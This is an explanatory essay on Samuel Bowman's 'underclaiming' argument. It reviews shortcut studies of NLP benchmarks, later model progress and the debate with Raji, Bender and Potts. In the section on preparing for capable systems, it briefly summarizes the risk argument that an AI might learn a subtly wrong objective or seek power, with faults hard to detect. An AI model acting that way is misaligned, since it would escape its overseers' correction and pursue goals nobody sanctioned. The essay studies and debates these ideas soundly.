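# The underclaiming argument: did shortcut critiques understate what language models can do?

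## Shortcut critiques of language benchmarks, 2017 to 2020

Language models are computer programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict and produce language. From 2017 on, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests these programs, published many studies in which a model scored well on a standard test by using a shortcut, a cue in the test data that let it predict the right answer without the skill the test's designers had in mind. Many readers took these studies as a guide to what language models could not do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, an NLP researcher at New York University, objected that the field had begun to underclaim, his word for stating or implying that current systems are less capable than they are. This is the opposite mistake to hype, or overclaiming, which exaggerates what systems can do.

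Bowman did not dispute the shortcut studies, and had co-written one of the best known. The dispute is over what follows from them.

### Benchmarks and natural language inference

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which lets researchers compare systems by score. In most language benchmarks, a system learns from training examples, and researchers then measure its accuracy on test examples it has not seen. Accuracy means little without human and guessing scores to compare it with. An accuracy of 70% is impressive if people score 72% and blind guessing gives 33%, but unimpressive if guessing gives 65%.

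Much of the shortcut literature deals with one task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so the label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true, so the label is neutral.

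In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued that the only hard machine learning problem in natural language inference (NLI) is the one researchers wanted to study, extracting the meanings of sentences. On their account, a system has to handle quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity, and little else. If that is right, a high score is good evidence of language understanding, but the shortcut critiques challenged this premise.

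Two large datasets dominated research on natural language inference. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the first, the Stanford corpus (SNLI), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed photo captions to about 2,500 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and asked them to write three new sentences per caption, one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. This produced 570,000 labelled pairs, far more than any earlier resource of the kind, and within two years the best systems were within a few points of human accuracy. Williams and colleagues therefore built a harder successor, MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs and premises from ten genres, including phone calls, travel guides and government reports. A network that scored 86.7% on SNLI scored only about 72% on MultiNLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024)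 still used both datasets to test large language models.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Crowd workers who have to invent a false sentence every minute or so develop habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), again including Bowman, measured how much those habits revealed about the correct labels. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier never saw a premise, so it could not have been doing inference. Researchers call a model that sees only part of each example a partial-input baseline, and they use its score to measure how much a system can guess without the rest.

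"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" (2018) tested a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on test examples from the genres in its training data, where the most common label gets 35.4%, and 52.3% on examples from other genres, where the most common label gets 35.2%.

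To find out which words were responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Some words in the hypotheses appeared with one label much more often than they would have if the word and label were unrelated. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction, since negating something is the quickest way to write a false sentence. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Entailed hypotheses used generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" where the premise had a dog, a guitar or a beach. Neutral hypotheses added details that the premise neither supports nor rules out, such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" or a clause with "because". Length also helped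 predict the label, as half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. The instructions given to the hypothesis writers may be partly responsible, since their example of an entailed sentence contains both "animals" and "outdoors".

An annotation artifact is a shortcut that gets into a dataset through the way people wrote or labelled its examples. The problem is a skew across the dataset as a whole, not an error in any single example. A dog is an animal, for instance, and a system that knows this has learned something about language.

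Gururangan and colleagues also tested three strong networks of the time. They split each test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best network scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the field had overestimated the success of NLI models and that the task "remains a hard open problem". The drop is large, and they seem right about the overestimation. But the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by construction, and random guessing would get about a third of them right. A network that scored 72.7% on them was using something besides the cues that the simple classifier had found.

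### BERT and the argument task

Those three networks were soon out of date. In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a Google model trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, used 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. It adjusted the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training sets) to recover the 15% of words or word fragments that were prediction targets, most of them blanked out. The second, fine-tuning, continued the training on labelled examples of one particular task, again adjusting all the parameters. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, so anyone with a dataset could try BERT on it. BERT scored 86.7% on MultiNLI, where the best systems before pretrained models of this kind had reached 80.6%.

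In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao tested BERT on a task that should have been too hard for it. Each example gives a claim and a reason, and the system must choose which of two warrants, or unstated assumptions, connects the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. Ivan Habernal and colleagues, who designed the task, had written in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) that no system could solve it just by looking at which words occur.

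BERT scored 77.0% in the best of twenty runs and 71.2% in the median run, while untrained people averaged 79.8%. It had been fine-tuned on only 1,210 examples, which did not supply the knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the questions seem to need.

Niven and Kao suspected that cue words explained BERT's score, and the strongest cue they found was "not". In 64% of all examples it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and in 61% of those cases that warrant was the correct one. This made "not" a useful signal, since guessing would be right half the time. In the test portion, however, the warrant containing "not" was correct in only 52% of such cases, so the word alone cannot account for BERT's score. There were many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot".

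Niven and Kao then tested BERT on partial inputs, as had been done with NLI. Given only the two warrants, without the claim or reason, BERT still reached 71.2% in its best run. The best run was 75.0% with the reason added and 73.2% with the claim added instead. Niven and Kao added these two gains to the warrants-only score, got 77%, and concluded that they had accounted for BERT's whole performance. This calculation is loose because it combines the best runs of separately trained models, and the medians behave quite differently (67.5% with warrants alone, 57.4% with the reason added).

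Their last experiment is much stronger. They added a copy of every test example with the claim negated, which makes the correct warrant wrong and the wrong one correct. If the claim is now that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is right once and wrong once, so no word in it can predict whether it is correct. BERT's average fell to 50.4% and its best run to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also added negated claims to the training data, BERT scored above chance, which they attributed to further cues in the combination of claims and warrants.

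Niven and Kao wrote that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". In the next paragraph they called it "a very strong learner", because it relied on "not" less than simpler models did and had learned when to ignore the word. The two statements are compatible, since a strong learner trained on 1,210 examples full of cues will learn the cues.

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at shows in Germany in the early 1900s, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst demonstrated in 1907 that it was responding to involuntary movements of the person asking the questions. In The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019), the NLP researcher Benjamin Heinzerling compared BERT to the horse, saying that the model got right answers from cues its examiners did not know they were supplying. Heinzerling added that nobody thought BERT useless, but recommended that researchers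 assume a high-scoring model has learned nothing useful until someone proves otherwise.

Other critics used different methods. Robin Jia and Percy Liang (2017) added irrelevant sentences to reading passages. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, a challenge set on which particular shortcuts give the wrong answer. Several teams built test sets by keeping the questions that a chosen model got wrong.

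### The models that came after

The models changed while the critics worked, though BERT's direct successors kept its basic design and its reliance on fine-tuning. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found that Google had "significantly undertrained" BERT, and they got much better results by training longer and more carefully with the same basic method. In *DeBERTa*, He, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed how the model represents word order and reported 91.1% on MultiNLI, against 90.2% for RoBERTa. A larger DeBERTa scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, just above the human baseline of 89.8.

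OpenAI's GPT models took another route.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Usual way of setting it a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks before BERT | to 2018 | varied | training on the task's labelled examples |
| BERT | 2018 | up to 340 million | fine-tuning |
| RoBERTa, DeBERTa | 2019, 2020 | up to 1.5 billion (DeBERTa) | fine-tuning |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | up to 1.5 billion | prompting |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | up to 175 billion | prompting, often with examples |
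| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 2022 | up to 175 billion | written instructions |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | not published | written instructions |

Prompting means putting the task into the text that a model reads and having the model continue that text. Alec Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 this way in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), and in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues made it the standard way to test GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt typically has ten to a hundred. The model's parameters don't change. Results can depend heavily on the prompt. When asked to recover a word with stray punctuation between its letters, GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with a zero-shot prompt and 67% of the time with a few-shot prompt.

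The shortcut critiques were part of the case for testing models without fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues cited both Gururangan's study and Niven and Kao's as grounds for suspecting that fine-tuned models with human-level scores were worse than they looked. A model that has never trained on a benchmark has less opportunity to learn its quirks, but it also misses the benefit of that training. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE when the best fine-tuned system had 89.0. It was particularly weak at NLI, and on one adversarially collected NLI test, every version smaller than the full GPT-3 scored at chance.

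GPT-3 also differs from GPT-2 in scale. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists training data, model size and computation as the three dimensions of scaling, and in model size alone GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Only some abilities grew smoothly with scale. With few-shot prompts, a 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time, while the full model got 100% of the additions and 98.9% of the subtractions.

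A model trained on much of the web may have been trained on the test questions, or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. If the answers were there too, the model may not need a shortcut. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining was too expensive. They flagged every test example that shared a run of thirteen words with the training data and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. For a quarter of the benchmarks they flagged more than half the examples, yet most scores barely changed. Many of the matches were harmless, such as a source passage without its questions, but some were real contamination. They found 132 items from a well-known pronoun-resolution test in the training data, though GPT-3's score on the unflagged items was only 2.6% lower. They also searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit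 addition problems from the test and found 17.

OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 brought fine-tuning back, this time to make the model follow written requests in general instead of fitting one benchmark. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers kept the architecture and trained the model on people's judgements of its answers.

Gururangan and colleagues tested networks from before BERT, and Niven and Kao mainly tested BERT, fine-tuned on a small dataset. Within a year of the second study, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was several hundred times BERT's size and could perform tasks specified in a prompt. What did the findings show about the tests, about the models tested, and, if anything, about later models?

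## The underclaiming argument and the harm it attributes to understatement

Bowman (2021) argued that researchers had read the shortcut studies too broadly. Each study measured particular models on a particular test, but later papers cited the results as limits of language technology in general. The argument appeared in October 2021 as *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* and, in revised form, at a conference in Dublin in May 2022 as *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. In both versions, Bowman criticises how researchers write about failures and argues that this writing does harm. Readers can check how researchers write, but the harm is much harder to establish, and most of the disagreement is about the harm.

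### What counts as underclaiming

Researchers who overclaim usually exaggerate their own methods, but Bowman notes that those who underclaim often play down methods that other people developed earlier. Underclaiming therefore differs from modesty, which is caution in describing one's own work. A team that opens its paper by saying that existing models can't handle negation is making a factual claim about other people's work, and that claim needs evidence.

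Valid negative results and scepticism backed by evidence, such as that of Gururangan and colleagues, are not underclaiming. Niven and Kao's finding about BERT on the argument task is still valid, but anyone who cited it in 2021 as a limit of language models in general was underclaiming, because Niven and Kao had not tested GPT-3.

Whether a claim understates what a model can do can depend on its wording. In late 2022 Bowman and the Stanford linguist Chris Potts, who had co-supervised his doctorate, disagreed on Twitter about whether language models could reason about negation. Potts (2023) recounts in *Podcast episode* that both turned out to be right. The models did well when the question was part of a short, natural story and badly when Potts posed it as a semanticist would. The sound negative result was therefore that models struggle with formally posed questions about negation. Saying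 that they can't reason about negation would have been underclaiming, and saying without qualification that they can would have been overclaiming.

This definition is hard to apply, because to know that a claim understates a system's abilities, one has to know what the system can do, and that is often what is in dispute. In practice, Bowman usually argues that a negative claim lacks support, which is easier to show, but an unsupported claim can still be true.

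His main cases are of three types:

- Papers cite the failures of older models as if current models shared them.
- Papers treat a low score on an adversarially collected test set, whose questions researchers kept because some model got them wrong, as a measure of general ability.
- Papers take a philosophical argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, as a finding about how models will behave.

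He also points to two earlier studies that found overly strong negative claims in research on synonym substitution, where researchers swap words for synonyms to see whether a model changes its answer.

### The dispute over motive

Bowman blamed underclaiming on the fight against hype. He told Potts that he had occasionally heard colleagues say outright that overstating a system was deeply irresponsible, while understating it was excusable or even desirable. He saw this as a reaction to exaggeration by industry and by "places like OpenAI". The paper also argues, more sympathetically, that impressive benchmark scores had so often led to disappointment that it was rational to treat new ones with extreme scepticism.

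Bowman thanks contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on advanced AI safety, for helping develop the argument. One of them had doubted that the wish to counter hype explained much of the underclaiming, pointing out that academics underclaim in many fields, including fields with no hype to counter. This commenter offered more ordinary reasons. Authors want the best existing method to look bad because that widens the gap between it and their own. They want their work to solve a real problem that nobody else has solved. They are also careless with citations, so they keep citing even retracted papers for years. Some of Bowman's examples fit this account better than they fit his. One was a paper that cited an old failure to motivate a new method for fixing it. It would be odd to counter hype by saying that language systems can't do something and then presenting one that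 can.

A second commenter gave the example of Delphi, a new model that judges whether actions are ethical. Delphi scored 91%, while GPT-3 scored 52%, about what guessing would give. According to the commenter, GPT-3 got about 84% with a few examples and some work on the prompt. The wider gap made Delphi look better, so its developers had an obvious reason to lead with it that was unrelated to combating hype.

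Bowman agreed with much of this. He replied that an earlier draft had said something similar, and that he had changed it partly to save space and partly because a paper that criticises its readers will keep more of them if it assumes good motives. He also thought that the commercial-sounding incentives applied less well to the growing share of researchers who analyse models instead of building them. Still, he conceded that the charitable explanation had become implausible for some of the researchers he criticised. His 2021 abstract presented the practices as an effort to avoid reinforcing hype, and the 2022 version softened this to say that they were "often" a response to hype.

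The commenter seems to have made the stronger argument. Researchers' motives matter because different motives call for different remedies. Researchers who understate systems on principle might stop if persuaded that doing so causes harm. But if they do it to make their own results look better, appeals to the public good probably won't help much, and reviewers will have to insist on strong comparisons.

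### The argument from harm

In the 2022 talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman gave three reasons against underclaiming and called the argument for it superficially appealing. According to that argument, if researchers tell people that language systems don't work, fewer people will deploy them, and biased or unreliable systems will do less damage. One of Bowman's reasons against underclaiming is that NLP is supposed to be a science, and scientists shouldn't accept claims without good evidence. This reason doesn't depend on predicting consequences. The other two concern present and future harm.

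1. Misleading negative claims are common in the research literature.
2. People who operate language systems can see that a system works. If researchers tell them it doesn't, they will stop trusting researchers, even when the researchers are right about bias and other harms.
3. Society must start preparing for very capable systems long before they arrive, and it can't prepare for abilities that researchers deny.

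The first version did not make clear how understatement leads to lost trust. Its abstract said that underclaiming limited the field's ability to reduce short-term harms, which one reader complained sounded like a non sequitur. The 2022 abstract explains that underclaiming can damage researchers' credibility, which might make them less able to prevent harms such as biased content moderation and résumé screening.

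### How common are misleading negative claims?

Bowman supports this point with examples. They show that the problem exists, but he chose them because they illustrated it, so we can't tell from them how often it occurs.

A much larger study, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), searched a bibliographic database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated large language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. It compared each model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from the same company. The gap was widening by about four points a year.

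Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates behind those numbers, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the testing took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was smaller, at 3.52 points. There is a lag on either figure, but the larger one depends on estimated dates.

Testing an old model doesn't mislead readers if the paper clearly says which model it tested, but abstracts often don't say. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% a year. In their example, a team tests a small, cheap model with reasoning switched off and no access to tools, and writes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical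 diagnosis". A doctor who reads only the abstract and the headline naturally concludes that AI in general can't diagnose patients, and can't tell how little the team tested.

This is good evidence that the conditions for underclaiming are widespread, but it does not show that false negative claims are widespread. Favourable results can lag behind the frontier too, as when a paper reports that an old model passed a medical exam. Gringras and Salahshoor tested for an asymmetry between favourable and unfavourable conclusions and did not find a statistically significant one. They did not rerun any of the experiments on newer models, some of which might fail in the same way, and they acknowledge that a finding is not false just because the model tested was behind the frontier. The study also covers the years after Bowman wrote and mostly concerns applied fields, where researchers may have had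 no stake in disputes within NLP.

Bowman's premise therefore holds in a modified form. Researchers very often describe a result for one dated model as a result about AI. When that result is a failure, readers are likely to underestimate current systems. Nobody has measured how often readers end up with a false belief.

### Do false negative claims cost critics their credibility?

The claim that understatement backfires is plausible. A company that runs a content filter every day will notice if the filter catches most of what it should. If a researcher then tells the company that such filters are hopeless and that this one treats some dialects unfairly, the company may ignore both remarks, even if the second is correct.

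When a commenter asked whether the claim had any empirical basis, Bowman said he had not had the time or expertise to look for one. He thought other applied sciences had probably been through something comparable, but he knew of no good analogy. This is a serious gap in the argument, because much of the case about present-day harm depends on the claim.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes some relevant cases, which give the premise little support. New York's transport authority tested facial recognition, reportedly with a 100% error rate, and continued the programme. An Indiana governor kept an automated welfare system after denials of applications rose by 54%. The state had a $1.4 billion contract with the companies involved. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating on English exams taken by foreign students, and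 classed 97% of the tests as suspicious. The Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the method and had not yet consulted anyone who had it.

None of the operators in these cases compared what critics said with how the system performed, as the operator in Bowman's argument does. Money and official commitment seem to have mattered more. An operator who wrongly believes that a system works will also dismiss critics who correctly say that it doesn't, so operators can stop listening to researchers who never underclaimed.

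The cases make it doubtful that researchers' credibility usually decides whether a harmful system stays in use. They don't refute Bowman, because they involve true reports of failure and the premise is about false ones. People who ignore a correct critic could also trust an incorrect one even less.

By 2023 Bowman was emphasizing a different audience. Having spent time at Anthropic, an AI company, he told Potts he saw a risk that outsiders would not take capable researchers seriously, thinking they had no interest in current progress. He feared the field would split between people convinced that models work and people convinced they don't. Potts replied that, if anything, researchers were being taken very seriously at the time. Neither had data, but the newer version of the worry is more believable, because engineers who build language models can check a claim about them in an afternoon.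 The Home Office could not check claims about its voice recognition that easily.

### Preparing for abilities that researchers deny

Most of Bowman's argument concerns systems that did not yet exist. Many of the most important effects of language technology, good and bad, depend on it working very well. His 2022 talk lists worldwide access to excellent education and medical advice among the good effects, and sudden mass unemployment, surveillance and possible catastrophe among the bad. Technical and policy work on these effects takes years, so it has to begin while the systems are still mediocre. He argued that widespread underclaiming made it hard for NLP researchers to take that work seriously.

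The paper introduces those researchers to arguments they seldom met in their own literature. Companies that build powerful systems might escape accountability. A system might learn a subtly wrong objective, or learn that gaining power helps it pursue almost any objective. Because nobody can read a neural network directly, these faults might be hard to spot. Bowman thought none of the arguments conclusive, but as far as he knew, no simple attempt had refuted any of them.

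He didn't need his readers to share these worries. If the worries are justified, NLP researchers should shift towards understanding and controlling models. If they rest on a misunderstanding of the technology, NLP researchers are well placed to correct it, and could free a great deal of money for better uses. One foundation alone had spent over $200 million on research into such risks. Either way, someone has to describe accurately what current systems can do. This is the most persuasive passage in the paper, because it gives sceptics and worriers the same reason to report honestly.

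The same figures also weaken the premise. A foundation, two leading laboratories and, by Bowman's account, a British prime minister were already acting on concerns about AI while NLP researchers were supposedly denying the abilities in question. Bowman himself says that NLP lacked contact with the people working on long-term risk. The harm of underclaiming may have been that preparation went ahead without the researchers who knew most about language, which is bad but much less harmful than no preparation.

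Raji and colleagues provide an example of the attitude that troubled him. In 2022 they called fears of losing control of an intelligent system "extremely premature" and said it was uncontroversial that such fears were far from being realised. They reasoned that a system has to work before it can work too well. This is logically correct but poor advice about timing, because it leaves no room for work that has to be finished before the systems arrive. The advice has looked worse since November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced an organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, to get early warning of its effects.

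### The case that overclaiming does more damage

Bowman never denied that hype was a serious problem. Raji and colleagues go further, arguing that unjustified faith in AI is the neglected danger. They took a public database of more than 800 controversies over automated systems, kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them by cause. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Some had bad data or no safeguards, and others broke down in conditions their makers had not planned for. In the last group, someone had lied about the system or overstated what it could do.

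Michigan's fraud-detection system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Language technology has failed in similar ways. When someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, its search engine, which used a large language model, listed things *not* to do.

Raji and colleagues add that critics of AI often accept exaggerated claims about it. They borrow the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that overstates what a technology can do in order to overstate its dangers. For instance, researchers who warned that Cambridge Analytica could steer elections by profiling voters had accepted the company's sales pitch, even though its product was barely better than chance at assigning personality scores.

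Bowman thought critics were too ready to say that systems fail, while Raji and colleagues thought critics too readily assumed that they work. Both can be right, because Bowman took his examples from technical papers on language models, and Raji and colleagues took theirs from policy proposals, ethics guidelines and debates about fairness. Bowman lists Deborah Raji among the people whose conversation helped him develop his argument.

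Raji and colleagues can name people who lost money, homes or their liberty, while Bowman can name nobody harmed by an understatement. Some of this difference arises because harm from understatement is harder to document. A journalist can report on a man wrongly arrested after a false face match, but no database could list the safety research that nobody started in 2019, or the patients who went without a useful tool because a doctor had read that such tools were useless. Many of the 283 cases also have little to do with language models. The record shows that overclaiming has done great harm, but it provides almost no evidence about how much harm underclaiming has done.

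There is better historical evidence that hype backfires than that understatement does. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the "AI winters", the periods when funding for the field collapsed. Official reports in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973 found much enthusiasm but disappointing results, and governments cut their support. This is Bowman's mechanism in reverse, since outsiders stopped believing researchers whose claims went beyond what their systems did. It suggests that he was right to think credibility is fragile.

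Bender also goes too far in places, describing protein folding, chess, translation and text generation as the work of separate, purpose-built systems that marketing has lumped together. That is fair for protein folding, but by 2020 GPT-3 could already translate, answer questions and do arithmetic from prompts alone. A reader who relied on Bender's description to judge language models in 2026 would seriously underestimate them.

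Other critics of hype have avoided this. Arvind Narayanan popularised "snake oil" as a name for AI products that don't do what their sellers promise. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, he and Sayash Kapoor say that calling AI "normal" is not meant to understate its impact, and that electricity and the internet were normal in the same sense. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep improving quickly but doubted that society would change at the same speed. Promising drugs found by AI will still have to go through clinical trials, so they want to know whether the trials can become faster. They also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first test of AI agents doing open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting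 papers.

If they are right, an accurate account of capabilities is necessary for preparation but far from sufficient. Morris (2026) separates the questions in the same way in *VET*, which sorts American public talk about AI by whether speakers think AI is good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they expect it to advance and spread. Morris warns that hype leads people to overtrust current systems and to generalise from tasks the systems do well to tasks they do badly, while stories of doom may turn people against safe and useful tools. These inferences about how stories affect the public are reasonable, though nobody seems to have compared the effects of one exaggeration with those of the opposite one.

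### Potts's objection

Potts pressed Bowman hardest on the advice researchers give when people ask for it. Some people write for help running a Stanford model that was trained on film reviews, which they are using to screen job applications. Potts's impulse is to tell them to stop at once, and to say the same to a lawyer who hopes ChatGPT will interpret contracts. Potts admitted that this might be under-hyping, since some version of each project would probably work, but thought a blunt "no way" could prevent real harm.

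Bowman replied that he had written for researchers about how they talk to one another, not about what they tell the press or the public. He agreed that screening job applicants with such a model was a terrible idea. But researchers can point to good evidence for that, so they don't need to make the sweeping claim that models don't work.

That works for the job applications, where the facts plainly support Potts. It works less well for the lawyer, who needs an answer today about a system nobody has tested on contracts. "We don't know, so don't rely on it" would be accurate and nearly as protective as "no way". Potts came close to this position later in the conversation, suggesting that researchers might sometimes have to stay silent. Bowman's distinction between talk among researchers and talk to the public is also hard to maintain, because doctors, lawyers and journalists read abstracts too.

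Raji and colleagues offer another reason to prefer the accurate answer, although they had a different purpose. They point out that American law deals with broken products much more readily than with biased ones. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving an intent to deceive. Buyers can sue over goods that aren't fit for their purpose. Even discrimination law requires that a hiring tool predict what it is supposed to predict. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they write. These remedies all depend on the system actually being broken. A critic who tells a court that a working product doesn't work will lose, and may also undermine a sound complaint about bias.

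### A rule for reporting failures

Bowman's remedy is modest. Reviewers already challenge authors who exaggerate, and he asks them to hold negative claims to the same standard. He also proposes a rule of thumb, modelled on the "Bender Rule", which asks researchers to name the languages they study and which takes its name from Emily Bender. Anyone who describes a machine learning model's failure on a test should make clear:

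1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models in its area;
3. whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

Niven and Kao's study shows how this would work. They named the model, which was among the best available at the time, and explained the purpose of their final test. They could hardly have done more in 2019, but by the end of 2020 the answer to the second question had changed. Authors cannot keep a published paper up to date, so most of the responsibility falls on those who cite a failure later, the people Bowman was mainly criticising.

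Bowman deliberately applies the rule to failures and not to successes. This looks like a bias in favour of the technology, but he gives his reason in a footnote. Researchers tend to repeat successful tests on each new generation of models, so they soon find out if a success no longer holds. They tend not to retest failures, so they may keep citing an old failure long after newer models have overcome it.

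This is a good reason to worry more about old failures than old successes, but a weaker reason to exempt successes altogether. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese news into English as accurately as people did. Other researchers soon found that the claim did not hold when judges saw whole documents instead of single sentences, or when the software was compared with expert translators. Raji and colleagues observe that Microsoft still displayed the claim prominently in its publicity four years later. Later models' successes would not have corrected the claim, because the comparison was flawed. Readers needed to know which human translators the system had matched, and on what material.

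The rule is also now incomplete, because it covers which model researchers used but not how they used it. By 2026, a model's score could depend heavily on whether it had tools or time to reason. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that covers these settings and applies to successes as well as failures. Following it would change reporting considerably, since only 21.2% of the papers they examined that tested reasoning models disclosed anywhere in the full text whether reasoning was switched on.

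## Citing the failures of older models as limits of current ones

Bowman's leading example of an outdated failure is a 2017 study of reading comprehension, published the year before BERT. The study was sound, and the weakness it exposed shrank a great deal over the next two years but did not disappear. In 2020 researchers were still citing the study as evidence about current systems.

### One distracting sentence

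Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems on SQuAD, which has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of words in the paragraph. Researchers score systems by F1, which measures how closely the words a system picks match the right ones, out of 100. In mid-2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang suspected that systems were finding a sentence that resembled the question and taking a name or date from it. If so, a sentence that resembled the question without answering it should lead the systems to wrong answers.

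They produced such sentences in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
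3. About fifty grammatical rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers separately correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

Jia and Liang added the finished sentence to the end of the paragraph. In AddSent, the main version of the test, they tried every approved sentence on the model and kept the one that made its answer worst. In AddOneSent, a milder version, they added an approved sentence at random, without testing it on the model first.

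One of Jia and Liang's paragraphs mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, one of the better systems correctly answered Elway. After they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested sixteen published systems on AddSent, which adds a distracting sentence to each passage, and the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Only four of the systems had been used to develop the method, so the other twelve were a fair test of whether it worked more generally. When those four got a question wrong that they had previously got right, they took the answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. This strongly supports the paper's explanation that the systems couldn't tell a sentence that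 answers the question from one that only shares words with it. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent, but much of that drop comes from keeping the worst of up to five attempts, since people make occasional mistakes anyway. On AddOneSent, which makes only one attempt, they scored 89.2.

### Later scores on the same test

Bowman compared the best system in the 2017 study with two pretrained models that other researchers had since run on the same test. The human scores below are from Jia and Liang.

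| | Year | Original SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| People | 2017 | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

Measured as 100 minus F1, error fell from 61 to 31 on AddSent and from 50 to 23 on AddOneSent. Bowman is therefore right that two years of progress had cut error roughly in half. Anyone who cited the 2017 numbers in 2020 to describe current systems overstated those systems' error by about a factor of two.

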